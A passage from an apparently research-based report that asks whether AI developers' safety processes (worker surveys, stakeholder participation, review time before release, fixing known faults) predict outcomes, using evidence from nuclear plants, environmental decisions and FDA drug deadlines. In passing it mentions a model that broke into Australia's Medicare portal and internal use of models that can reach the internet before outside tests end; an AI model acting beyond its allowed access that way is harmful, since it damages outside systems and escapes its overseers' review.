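Hazard exposure is less of a problem here than in the chemical company's data, because all the sites ran nuclear reactors under one regulator and the researchers counted shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. But the correlations for 2011 don't adjust for each plant's performance in 2010, so steady differences between plants could explain them. Several outcomes are also judgements by NRC inspectors. A plant where people speak freely and managers seem careful may make a better impression on inspectors as well as on its own staff. That can't explain the results for shutdowns or lost production, which don't depend on an inspector's opinion.

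Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that no plant in their sample had an accident comparable to Chernobyl, so their study, like the others, predicts lesser events.

### When process predicted best

| Test | Cases | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herek and colleagues, 1987 | 19 crises | More symptoms, worse outcomes | Hindsight; incomplete sources |
| Schafer and Crichlow, 2002 | 31 foreign policy decisions | Group structure and information processing related to outcomes | Hindsight |
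| Beus and colleagues, 2010 | 448 groups in 11 results | −0.24 with later injuries | Large differences between studies |
| Payne and colleagues, 2010 | 62 chemical sites | Up to −0.44 for housekeeping; about zero for audits | Many comparisons; no adjustment for size |
| Kongsvik and colleagues, 2011 | 28 offshore installations | Worse climate, more leaks afterwards | Small sample; earlier leaks related too |
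| Morrow and colleagues, 2014 | 63 nuclear sites | −0.12 to −0.45 with 11 measures a year later | Earlier performance not held constant |
| Kvalheim and colleagues, 2016 | Three major close calls | One installation below average beforehand | Too few incidents |

Better process was associated with better outcomes in every test large enough to show a relationship. The available correlations are mostly between −0.2 and −0.4, so process accounted for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in outcomes. A relationship of this size can help rank a large group of organisations by risk, but it is far too weak to justify certifying any one of them as safe.

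Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical. Their literature review, *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, found little empirical research on process safety indicators. In their view, nobody had yet demonstrated a logical connection between leading and lagging indicators, and research on safety culture had produced no conclusive evidence linking it to how safe a company is. Given the results from nuclear plants and offshore installations, this seems too harsh about whether indicators can predict outcomes, but it is fair about whether the research explains them. None of these studies followed a chain of events from a poor decision to a leak and then to an explosion, and a regulator who wants to prevent accidents needs to know where that chain can be broken.

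Results were stronger for outcomes that were frequent and close to the process being measured. The nuclear survey as a whole correlated most strongly with chemical impurities, which managers control fairly directly. The chemical company's most severe incidents couldn't be tested. In the injury studies, prediction was better over shorter periods, although the nuclear survey still predicted outcomes well in the following calendar year.

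Answers to questions about management's commitment to safety and the prompt correction of problems predicted later harm, while answers about attention to process safety in audits didn't. For AI, this suggests that whether a developer acts on its testers' findings may be more informative than whether it commissioned the tests. These comparisons come from small samples, so the evidence is only suggestive.

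Almost all of the workplace measures that predicted outcomes came from asking ordinary employees. The main AI scorecards don't do this, and the managers who answer the AI Safety Index's survey have an interest in getting a good grade. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff, like the one at the nuclear plants, would provide different evidence, and such surveys have a better record of predicting outcomes than either scorecard.

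Testing whether process predicts outcome at AI developers would take many more cases than there are developers. A researcher needs about 134 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. With the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, she could reliably detect only a correlation of about −0.8 or stronger, far stronger than any in these studies. She could get more cases by comparing teams within each company, as many of the injury researchers did, if the companies let her survey their staff and see each team's incident record.

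## Does stakeholder participation lead to better safety decisions?

The surveys at nuclear and chemical plants collected workers' views, whereas participation indicators mostly concern people outside the organisation, such as customers, neighbours, independent experts and campaign groups. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers that consult more of these people cause less harm. The largest relevant tests come from environmental policy, where agencies have consulted the public for decades about landfills, dams and toxic waste.

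### What outsiders can add, and what can go wrong

If Alder asked some hospitals about its launch plan, their IT staff might explain that they need four months to install a security fix, so a break-in would do more damage than Alder had assumed. An independent security expert might challenge the 1% risk estimate. Hospitals that helped design the safeguards might also be more willing to follow Alder's advice on protecting their networks. *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance* (Newig, Challies and colleagues, 2017) describes similar benefits for environmental decisions, among 19 mechanisms by which participation could help or harm.

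Participation could just as plausibly make safety decisions worse. Groups with money and staff can attend more meetings than volunteers, so they may dominate a process open to everyone. Campaigners who join a friendly working group may soften their demands and give up the lawsuits or protests that would have achieved more. If every participant has a veto, the group may settle for the weakest measure that all can accept.

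Consultation also takes time. The environmental processes in one large database lasted 45 months on average, far longer than AI developers usually wait between models. And an organisation may consult people after it has decided, as when OpenAI's outside testers finished too late to influence internal use of the model they were testing. A simple count of consultations would not distinguish these cases from a consultation that prevented a disaster.

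### Beierle's 239 cases

Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, screened more than 1,800 case studies and selected 239 in which US agencies had involved the public in an environmental decision. Three researchers coded over 100 attributes of each case, usually as low, medium or high. They practised on the same cases until they consistently agreed on two-thirds of the codes. One person then coded most cases alone. Beierle later published the study in *Risk Analysis* (2002).

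The score for outcome quality combined eight criteria. Four concerned how the decision compared with a likely alternative, such as whether it was more cost-effective, or whether some participants gained and none lost. The other four concerned what participants had contributed, such as new information or technical analysis. Of the 172 cases with enough information to score, 117 (68%) scored high, 24 medium and 31 low.

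The 68% doesn't show that participation improved these decisions, because every case involved participation. Beierle acknowledged that the ideal test would compare similar decisions made with and without stakeholders, but doubted that anyone could do this for more than a handful of cases. The scoring was also generous, since the coders assumed that any public input was better than none. They had only one criterion to go on in 72 of the 172 cases, and could judge cost-effectiveness in just 18, half of which scored high.

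Two checks make the result look somewhat more reliable. The share of high scores was 65% both when the coders compared decisions with an alternative and when they looked only at what participants had contributed. Cases scored only slightly higher (73% against 68%) when their author had been involved or had chosen them to illustrate success or failure.

The differences between types of process are more informative than the overall share because the coders applied the same criteria to every type. The last column of the table shows how often participants had good technical resources, either from their own training or from access to experts.

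| Type of process | High outcome quality | Good technical resources |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings and hearings | 53% (16 of 30) | 39% (9 of 23) |
| Advisory committees without consensus | 63% (26 of 41) | 66% (23 of 35) |
| Advisory committees seeking consensus | 69% (37 of 54) | 85% (45 of 53) |
| Negotiation and mediation | 81% (38 of 47) | 92% (34 of 37) |

Public participation differed widely at two toxic waste sites. At the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency held public meetings with a tightly controlled agenda. Residents had little technical help and contributed almost nothing to the decisions. At a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, an advisory committee worked for two years to reach consensus, drawing on its members' expertise and on outside consultants. The Department of Energy credited the committee with a clean-up plan that saved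 taxpayers more than $2 billion, but the department had set up the committee, so it wasn't a neutral judge.

Consensus-based processes may score better for reasons other than consensus. Beierle notes that they often last longer, have more money and attract more committed participants. The criteria may also favour them, because people rarely sign an agreement that makes them worse off, regardless of its effect on others. For example, Alder, its customers and a regulator could all gain from a launch while hospital patients bore the risk.

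Technical resources were only weakly correlated with outcome quality. Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation for ranked categories, was 0.22, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Beierle explains that the two scores measure different kinds of quality and that, in some cases, well-informed participants had little chance to influence the decision.

### A database of 305 decisions

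Jens Newig's research group at Leuphana University in Germany has a database of 305 environmental decisions, including some with little or no participation. The group could therefore check whether more participation was associated with better results, which is closer to the comparison Beierle wanted.

Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, explain that three people independently read about each case and rated the written decision from −4 to 4. A score of −4 was the worst realistic result for the environment, 0 meant the decision would make no difference, and 4 was the best realistic result. A plan to turn a short stretch of London's River Brent from a concrete channel back into a natural river averaged 2.6 because it was a clear improvement but left much of the river as it was. The coders' reliability across the database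 was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

The coders also rated three features of participation:

- **Representation:** which groups took part, and how strongly.
- **Communication:** how far participants exchanged reasons and learned from one another.
- **Power:** how much participants could shape or determine the decision.

In the group's main analysis of the 305 cases, published in 2023, all three features had some relationship with stronger environmental provisions. Power was the most stable predictor. More intensive communication was associated with stronger conservation measures, but not with stronger protection of people's health from environmental hazards.

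The main rival explanation is that strong environmental goals may lead agencies both to invite more participation and to make stricter decisions. Suppose 100 agencies have strong environmental goals and always make decisions that score 2, while 100 others always make decisions that score 0. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second invite participation, decisions with participation will average 1.6 (160 / 100) and those without it 0.4 (40 / 100). Participation would appear to add 1.2 points even though it had no effect on the decisions.

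The researchers therefore also coded each agency's environmental goals. *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, a conference paper by Jager, Challies and colleagues from the same group, reports that most effects of participation largely disappeared after adjusting for these goals, but the effect of giving participants influence remained. In the 2023 analysis, all three features still mattered after a similar adjustment. The result for influence is the most reliable because it appears in both analyses.

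How participation works is less clear. In another article, Newig, Jager and colleagues found that none of their measures of learning had a significant effect on environmental outcomes once they accounted for the process and its context. This casts some doubt on the idea that participation helps mainly because people learn from one another.

The features of participation that matter may also depend on the problem. Rose and colleagues separated problems that would take decades to fix, such as a leaking nuclear waste store, from those that people could fix sooner. Intensive discussion was associated with better decisions on long-term problems, while the representation of environmental and economic interests made no difference. For short-term problems, the pattern was the opposite. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) resembles a long-term problem in one respect, because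 a developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If the comparison holds, intensive discussion would matter more to decisions about releasing weights than having every interest group represented.

The scores measure how strict decisions were, so a regulator that refused every project would score very well. The coders rated what each decision required, so a good plan that nobody carried out could still score high. Only 286 of the 305 processes produced a decision to rate, so the scores would miss any deadlock that participation caused in the other 19.

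### The National Research Council's review

Three US agencies, including the EPA, asked the National Research Council to assess whether and when participation achieves its aims. The Council's report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), is broadly favourable. According to the news release *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), the Council concluded that participation, when done correctly, improves the quality of agencies' decisions and makes them more legitimate to those affected, and so more likely to be carried out effectively.

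A useful indicator has to define in advance what it means to do participation "correctly". If people call participation well done only after it has turned out well, the conclusion can't be wrong and can't help anyone forecast. One condition the Council offers is that agencies should have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. This fits the finding that participants' power matters.

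The Council also cautioned that participation done badly "has done more harm than good", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008). It was less concerned about delay, judging that the extra time tends to be worth it, as the Society of Environmental Journalists reported. That judgement may not apply to an urgent security flaw in an AI model, where even a week's delay could be too long.

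Evidence is mixed on whether participation helps agencies carry out decisions. Beierle mentions an earlier study of environmental planning around the Great Lakes, in which he and a colleague found no consistent link between good participation and implementation. He also cites research showing that parties often reopened negotiated regulations after later disputes.

### The AI Pluralism Index

Most AI scorecards give participation little weight. A 2025 Future of Life Institute scoring table includes a criterion for whether developers consult the public or seek guidance from regulators when they set their risk tolerance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored 0%. The criterion makes up 0.9% of the total score (0.50 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25), so starting to consult the public would barely improve a company's result.

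The AI Pluralism Index puts much more emphasis on participation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), by the index's creator, Rashid Mushkani, defines pluralism as the degree to which the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index gives equal weight to four areas: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability.

A company earns credit for a consultation only if a public record shows what it did with the input. For full credit, the record must identify who makes the decision, describe the process and state the result. A published summary of comments with the company's response to each would qualify, but a feedback form with no record of what happened to the answers would earn nothing. This rule addresses the weakness of simply counting consultations and is close to the Council's condition that agencies use what they hear.

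The drawback is that coders often can't find a record. Mushkani handles missing evidence in three ways. Suppose coders look for ten practices at Alder but find enough evidence to score only four. Alder's coverage (the share of indicators with evidence) is then 40%. It gets full marks on three of those four practices and zero on the other.

- **Evidence score:** count the six unknown indicators as zero. Alder gets 3 / 10 = 0.30.
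- **Known-only score:** leave out the unknown indicators. Alder gets 3 / 4 = 0.75.
- **Optimistic score:** count the unknown indicators as full marks. Alder gets (3 + 6) / 10 = 0.90.

The evidence score treats a company that consults privately like one that doesn't consult at all. The known-only score rests on the assumption that hidden practices are as good as visible ones, which is doubtful when companies choose what to publish. Mushkani recommends the evidence score for buyers and for safety-critical uses. For research, he recommends reporting the known-only score with the full range.

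If *K* is the known-only score and *C* is coverage, then

evidence score = *C* × *K*

optimistic score = *C* × *K* + (1 − *C*)

The gap between the two is 1 − *C*, so it depends only on how much evidence is missing. In the pilot, OpenAI had a known-only score of 0.32 with coverage of about 40%, and Anthropic had 0.20 with about 28%. The other two scores in the table are estimates from the formulas, on the assumption that each company's coverage is the same in all four areas.

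| Company | Coverage | Evidence score | Known-only score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 40% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic | About 28% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

OpenAI is ahead on the first two scores and Anthropic on the third, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show which company is more pluralistic. The pilot found that OpenAI has published more of the records needed for the index. Median coverage across the pilot was only about 18%, so a typical company's lowest and highest possible scores would be more than 0.8 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

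These scores also combine all four areas. Mushkani notes that some organisations got most of their credit from transparency while doing poorly on participation or accountability. Testing whether participation predicts safety would require the separate participation score.

### What developers have done with public input

Developers have mostly asked the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow the results. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about its models' behaviour, then changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act.

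In both cases the input had a visible effect, which many public hearings don't have. OpenAI's revision might count as a small safety decision, since changing a model's rules can change its risk. But neither company asked participants whether a particular model was safe enough to launch, or what evidence should make the company withdraw it. These exercises therefore can't show whether public input improves release decisions.

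Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June after a warning from a partner, reportedly Amazon. This is a clearer case of an outsider affecting a safety decision, but the warning influenced a regulator's decision and came from a technology company with the skills to test the model. The case provides little evidence of what ordinary users could contribute.

Dated notes like those proposed above for regulators would make it easier to trace how developers use outside advice. If Alder had planned to launch on March 1 and then delayed until April because hospitals needed time to install a fix, outsiders could see that the hospitals' advice had changed the launch date. An unchanged plan would be harder to interpret, because Alder might have ignored the advice or received none that justified a change.

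### Lay participation and expert challenge

Participation can mean asking ordinary people what they want or asking specialists what the developer has got wrong, and evidence that one works isn't evidence that the other does.

The environmental studies offer limited evidence about ordinary people. Beierle had information on participants' technical knowledge in 112 cases. Most participants had significant technical capacity in 45 of these, at least some did in another 50, and participants had little obvious expertise in the remaining 17. One public task force, on power plants in Minnesota, included two physicists and a university biologist. Such members may have contributed a lot to the good results in these cases, and a survey of randomly chosen chatbot users would lack their expertise.

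Evidence about experts doesn't apply to the public either. If outside testers or drug advisory committees prevent bad decisions, it is probably because they can find errors in technical work. A panel of citizens is unlikely to notice that Alder's hacking tests were too easy.

Citizens have a stronger claim to be heard on how much risk is acceptable. Security engineers can estimate whether Alder's launch carries a 1% or a 5% chance of a serious break-in, but they have no special authority on whether the benefits justify a 1% chance, because that depends on what people value and who would be hurt. Similarly, an expert could judge whether a model is likely to exceed xAI's limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the people at risk might reasonably want a say in where that limit is set.

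The AI Pluralism Index groups public consultations with outside testing of models for flaws. A company that surveyed a million users could therefore earn similar credit to one whose testers found a dangerous flaw before launch. A researcher trying to predict harm should score these practices separately, and would need to know who took part in each, how much power they had and whether they were consulted early enough to change the decision.

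## Do staged assessment and time for review lead to fewer safety problems?

Staged assessment, with reviews at set points in a project, is one way to get outside advice early enough to matter. How well it works probably depends on how much time the reviewers get. The best evidence on this comes from American drug regulation, where Congress imposed deadlines in 1992. Researchers later compared drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline with drugs they approved at other times.

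### What each stage needs

Before a project starts, its managers have to settle what evidence each review requires, who carries it out, what result stops the project and who may overrule the reviewers. Alder's rules might look like this:

| Review before | Evidence | Reviewers | Result that stops the project | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Forecast of the model's abilities; plan to prevent theft | Head of security | No working protection against theft | Chief executive, in writing |
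| Use by staff | First hacking tests; trial of the monitoring system | Head of security and test team | Monitoring misses a simulated break-in | Chief executive, in writing |
| Access for a few customers | Reports from two outside groups; test of the filter | Review board | Filter lets through 1% or more of hacking requests | Nobody |
| Public release | Record of misuse by the first customers | Review board | Serious misuse that the filter missed | Board of directors, with published reasons |

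If the chief executive could overrule every review without giving a reason, the reviewers would only be advisers. And if nobody had written down the 1% limit beforehand, managers with a launch date to meet could decide that 3% was good enough.

New medicines go through similar stages. According to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020), companies typically test thousands of compounds to find one worth trying in humans. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves roughly 60% of the applications it receives. These figures imply that of every 100 drugs entering human trials, about 83 drop out before their companies apply for approval, the FDA rejects about 7, and about 10 are approved. The earlier stages therefore stop far more drugs than the FDA does. Similarly,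 if a final review at Alder never stops a launch, it might be a formality, or the earlier reviews might already have caught the problems.

An outsider could count at least three things if developers published the dates and results of their reviews:

- the days between the final version of a model and its release
- the days that outside testers had with the model
- the share of reviews, at all stages, that stopped the project or changed the plan.

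The first two are useful only if more time leads to better decisions, and the drug studies bear on that.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

For decades, critics complained that the FDA was too slow. Under the 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the FDA has to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit was originally 12 months for most drugs and six for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve substantially on existing treatments. Congress cut the 12 months to 10 in 1997. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another drug law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

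The law rewards the FDA for meeting the deadline, not for general speed. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) point out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that officials have much less reason to hurry once a deadline has passed, because the drug can no longer count toward the annual goal. Approvals should therefore cluster just before the deadline and become less frequent after it.

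Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published the best-known test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before the deadline as at any other time, CTV News reported. Drugs approved in those two months had four to five times the rate of later withdrawal or serious safety warnings. One was the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

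The FDA immediately disputed this with its own figures, which also showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, though the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, said it wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse if it had doubts about safety. Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, also challenged the study in the journal that year. Carpenter's team rechecked its numbers and stood by them.

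The two sides agreed on which group had more withdrawals but disagreed about whether chance could explain the difference. Withdrawals are so rare that counting a single one in the other group can change whether the difference is statistically significant. If 5 of 100 near-deadline drugs and 2 of 200 others were withdrawn, chance would produce a gap that unusual about 4% of the time, which would count as significant. If the counts were 4 and 3 instead, it would do so about 23% of the time. Small differences in how each side dated an approval or classified a withdrawal could therefore matter a lot.

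### A longer sample

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They began with the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For non-priority drugs still awaiting approval in a given month of review, the table compares the chance of approval that month with the chance in the same month of review before the deadlines existed.

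| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 times | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 times | 7.8 times |
| 12 | 11.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 14 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. Priority drugs had a separate peak in month six, when approval was about 17 times as likely as before the law. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadlines.

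The researchers then tracked 337 drugs after approval and compared those the FDA had approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many earlier drugs treated the same disease. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious label warning.

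| Event after approval | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but their ranges are wide. The range for withdrawals runs from a modest increase to a very large one.

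Statistical adjustment can mislead when two groups are very different, so the researchers also tried matching. They paired near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times and, in one version, discarded any drug without a close counterpart. The results varied a little with the method, but near-deadline drugs did not have significantly fewer problems in any of these checks. Matching works only on recorded characteristics, so it can't account for any doubts that reviewers had about a drug but didn't record. The researchers accept that they can't rule out such doubts.

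### Two studies from 2017

Two later studies of the same question reached different answers. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and official safety communications, and found that 32% of the products had at least one. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events that other products had (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05).

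In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller, Nardinelli and other FDA researchers found that neither the size of a drug's clinical trials nor how close its approval came to the deadline predicted a boxed warning or safety withdrawal. They used an internal database of 219 drugs, of which 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 were withdrawn. They concluded that information available before approval may not be enough to foresee these problems.

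That conclusion is too strong, because a study of this size could easily have missed a doubling of the risk. Suppose the FDA approved a third of the 219 drugs near a deadline. With only 30 boxed warnings, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the odds of a warning were at least about 3.2 times as high for those drugs. With only 11 withdrawals, the odds of withdrawal would have to be about six times as high.

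The choice of period matters too. Schick and colleagues included only drugs submitted after November 21, 1997. By then the FDA had approved Rezulin, a diabetes drug later withdrawn because of liver damage, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug withdrawn because of muscle damage. The 2008 study had drawn attention to both as near-deadline approvals. Leaving them out was a side effect of a reasonable starting date, but with 11 withdrawals in all, two more could have changed the result.

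A roughly twofold increase fits all of these results. It lies within every range in the 2012 study, is close to Downing and colleagues' estimate, and is too small for the FDA team to have reliably detected. The four- to fivefold figure from 2008 was probably too high.

### Do late reviews only mark harder cases?

A drug with a confusing safety record takes longer to review and may well cause more safety problems afterwards, however well the reviewers do their job. If so, a long review would only indicate a difficult decision. Some evidence fits this explanation. In Downing and colleagues' study, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events (a ratio of 0.46), presumably because many of them were easy decisions.

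But difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, the drugs that missed the deadline should have had the worst record, since they took longest, but in the 2008 study they did better than the drugs approved just before the deadline. The 2012 estimates support the same conclusion. Under the 10-month deadline, the estimated chance of approval in months eight and nine was zero, so many of the non-priority drugs in the comparison group must have been approved after the deadline. They were probably at least as hard to review as the drugs that met it.

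When the FDA turns down an application, the work often goes back to the company, which can return with more evidence. Drugs approved after the deadline may therefore have been safer because the company had answered the reviewers' questions, rather than because the reviewers had more time. That would be a reason to design staged assessments that give reviewers the power to send a project back as well as a longer schedule.

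Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs, which get shorter reviews, were 3.5 times as likely as other drugs to receive a boxed warning after approval. The shorter reviews may not explain the difference, because the two groups aren't directly comparable. Priority drugs often treat more serious conditions, for which "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable", in the researchers' words as quoted by Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*.

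### December approvals

A fairer test would use a deadline unrelated to how hard a drug is to review. Cohen and colleagues used the end of the calendar year. Across their sample from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave 18.6% of all approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. As far as the researchers know, none of these regulators has an official target for the calendar year, and the FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September. The researchers think officials like to finish pending work before a new year.

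Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved in other months, after controlling for the disease and the year of approval. The difference is clearly significant in the European data but falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold in the American data. It was larger in years when December was especially busy. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more adverse effects, but drugs approved that week in Europe, where Thanksgiving isn't a holiday, did not.

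The researchers checked whether drugs approved in December were riskier to begin with. These drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and differences in how many people took them didn't explain the gap in the United States. To test whether companies had timed their riskiest applications to get a hurried December review, the researchers also worked out when each application was due for a decision. They found more adverse effects only among drugs actually approved in December, not among those due for a decision then.

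This is better evidence about cause than the deadline studies offer, although regulators still chose which drugs to finish in December. It also allows a rough estimate of the harm. About 77 drugs a year are approved in December in the United States and the European Union, and other drugs average 1,200 adverse effect reports each. A 20% increase would mean about 18,500 extra reports a year, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which implies about 1,400 deaths a year. But a report doesn't prove that the drug was responsible, and the estimate leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Carpenter and colleagues likewise accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

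Cohen and colleagues suggest a holding period, in which officials take a second look in January at drugs they approved in the December rush. They also suggest limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month. Either would add little delay compared with abolishing deadlines. The share of decisions made on time can mislead anyone scoring a regulator, because officials can raise it by rushing.

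### What reviewers skip when time runs out

None of these studies observed a review, so they can't show which part of it suffers under a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues found some evidence that deadlines reduce the use of outside advice. The FDA can ask an advisory committee of independent experts to examine a drug in public before it decides whether to approve it. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before a committee than those reviewed before the deadlines existed. Drugs approved just before a deadline were also less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but that difference was significant in only one of two models.

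FDA staff gave a similar account when government inspectors surveyed them in 2003. They worried about having too little time to consult advisers and about rushing to finish drug labels at the end of the process. Doctors rely on labels to learn who shouldn't take a drug and what to watch for, so a hurried label can put patients at risk even when the approval was sound. The equivalent for an AI model would be the safeguards and usage limits that a developer settles in the last days before launch.

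If late consultation is what suffers, what happens in the final days before launch matters more than the total number of days. Outsiders could ask whether the developer shortened the external tests when the schedule slipped, and whether anyone retested the safeguards after the last change.

### Measuring time before an AI release

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made testing more efficient. This is plausible, since a machine can run overnight what used to take people weeks. But automated tests mostly find what their designers thought to look for, and abilities like those found late in GPT-4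 may take longer to discover.

The newspaper also reported that safety tests often covered an earlier version of a model rather than the final one. A developer could report a month of outside access even though nobody outside had seen the model it released. The count of days should therefore start when the final version is ready, or after the last change that could affect its safety.

The drug studies suggest also measuring the time between the end of the assessment and a launch date that the company has already announced. Suppose Alder's testers deliver their report on February 10. If the sales team has promised the model for February 12, the review board has two days to read the report, and fixing the filter would mean breaking the promise. If the launch is on March 1, the board has 19 days. A measure of outside access alone would be the same in both cases, because the testers did the same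 work.

A long gap before public release can make a risk easy to miss, because employees often use a model first. Suppose that Alder finished the model on January 10, let staff use it from January 12, gave outside testers access from January 20 to February 10, and launched it on March 1. Staff would have had access for eight days before outside testing began.

| Measure | Days |
|---|---|
| From final model to public release | 50 |
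| Outside testers' access | 21 |
| From end of outside tests to public release | 19 |
| From end of outside tests to first use by staff | −29 |

The first three numbers look acceptable. The negative number means that staff had been using the model for 29 days before the outside tests ended. OpenAI acknowledged to the AI Safety Index that it had a similar overlap, but didn't say how many days it lasted. Internal use of a model that can run programs and reach the internet on its own can do harm even before release, so internal use needs its own review.

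Some models, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, are never meant for the public, so review time can't be measured back from a launch date. It would be better to measure it back from the point when a model first gets the means to affect outside systems, whether during training, testing or use by an employee. By that measure, someone should also review a safety test with a live internet connection before it runs.

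Developers can also add a stage at release by giving a model to a few customers first. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5 to vetted organisations could be such a stage, but limited access works as staged assessment only if someone examines the first customers' experience and can stop the wider release. Otherwise it limits harm for a while without informing the decision to release more widely.

Even a well-run limited release will miss rare problems. If one session in 10,000 leads to serious misuse, a trial of 1,000 sessions has less than a 10% chance of including at least one case. It would take about 30,000 sessions to raise the chance to 95%. Drug trials also miss rare problems. In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to a product's first safety event was 4.2 years, by which time most AI models would have been replaced.

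A researcher who wanted to repeat the drug studies with AI would have to use problems that appear sooner, such as ways around a model's safeguards found within a month of launch. She could also copy the December comparison by looking at models that developers rushed out for a conference they had scheduled long before, since the date of a conference is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. But companies may save their most capable models for conferences, so she would have to compare models of similar ability. She would also need each developer's original schedule to know which launches it had rushed.

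## Does keeping commitments and correcting known problems predict safety?

A review that finds a fault prevents harm only if someone then fixes it. Follow-through consists of correcting faults and keeping public promises, and a developer can be good at one and bad at the other. There is some evidence that correcting faults predicts safety, but hardly any that keeping promises does.

### Two measures that can disagree

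The simplest measure of promise-keeping is the share of commitments met on time:

commitments kept = commitments met by their due date / commitments that have fallen due

Corrections need weights, because a typing error in a manual matters much less than a filter that doesn't work. Give each fault a weight *w* for its severity, and let *c* be 1 if the company fixed it on time and 0 if it didn't. Then

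corrections on time = Σ(*w* × *c*) / Σ*w*

where Σ means the sum over all the faults that were due for correction.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have ten public commitments to meet and 20 known faults to fix this year. At both companies, the critical fault is a monitoring system that misses simulated break-ins.

| | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitments met | | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
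| Minor faults fixed on time | 1 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Serious faults fixed on time | 10 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Critical faults fixed on time | 50 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| **Commitments kept** | | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Corrections on time, unweighted** | | **80%** | **85%** |
| **Corrections on time, weighted** | | **96%** | **27%** |

Birch publishes its reports on schedule and clears the easy items from its list, so it scores higher on the first two measures. Alder is late with half its reports but has fixed everything that could cause a disaster. The weights are a matter of judgement, and a less steep set (1, 2 and 4) narrows the gap to 85% against 69%. A company should therefore set its weights before anyone knows which faults will still be open at the end of the year.

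The Texas City refinery explosion shows why a count of uncorrected problems should be weighted by severity. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workers restarted the unit even though staff had already reported faults in the tower's level indicator, its sight glass and a pressure control valve. An unweighted count would have treated these the same as three minor faults, such as broken lights in the car park.

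### What chemical companies track

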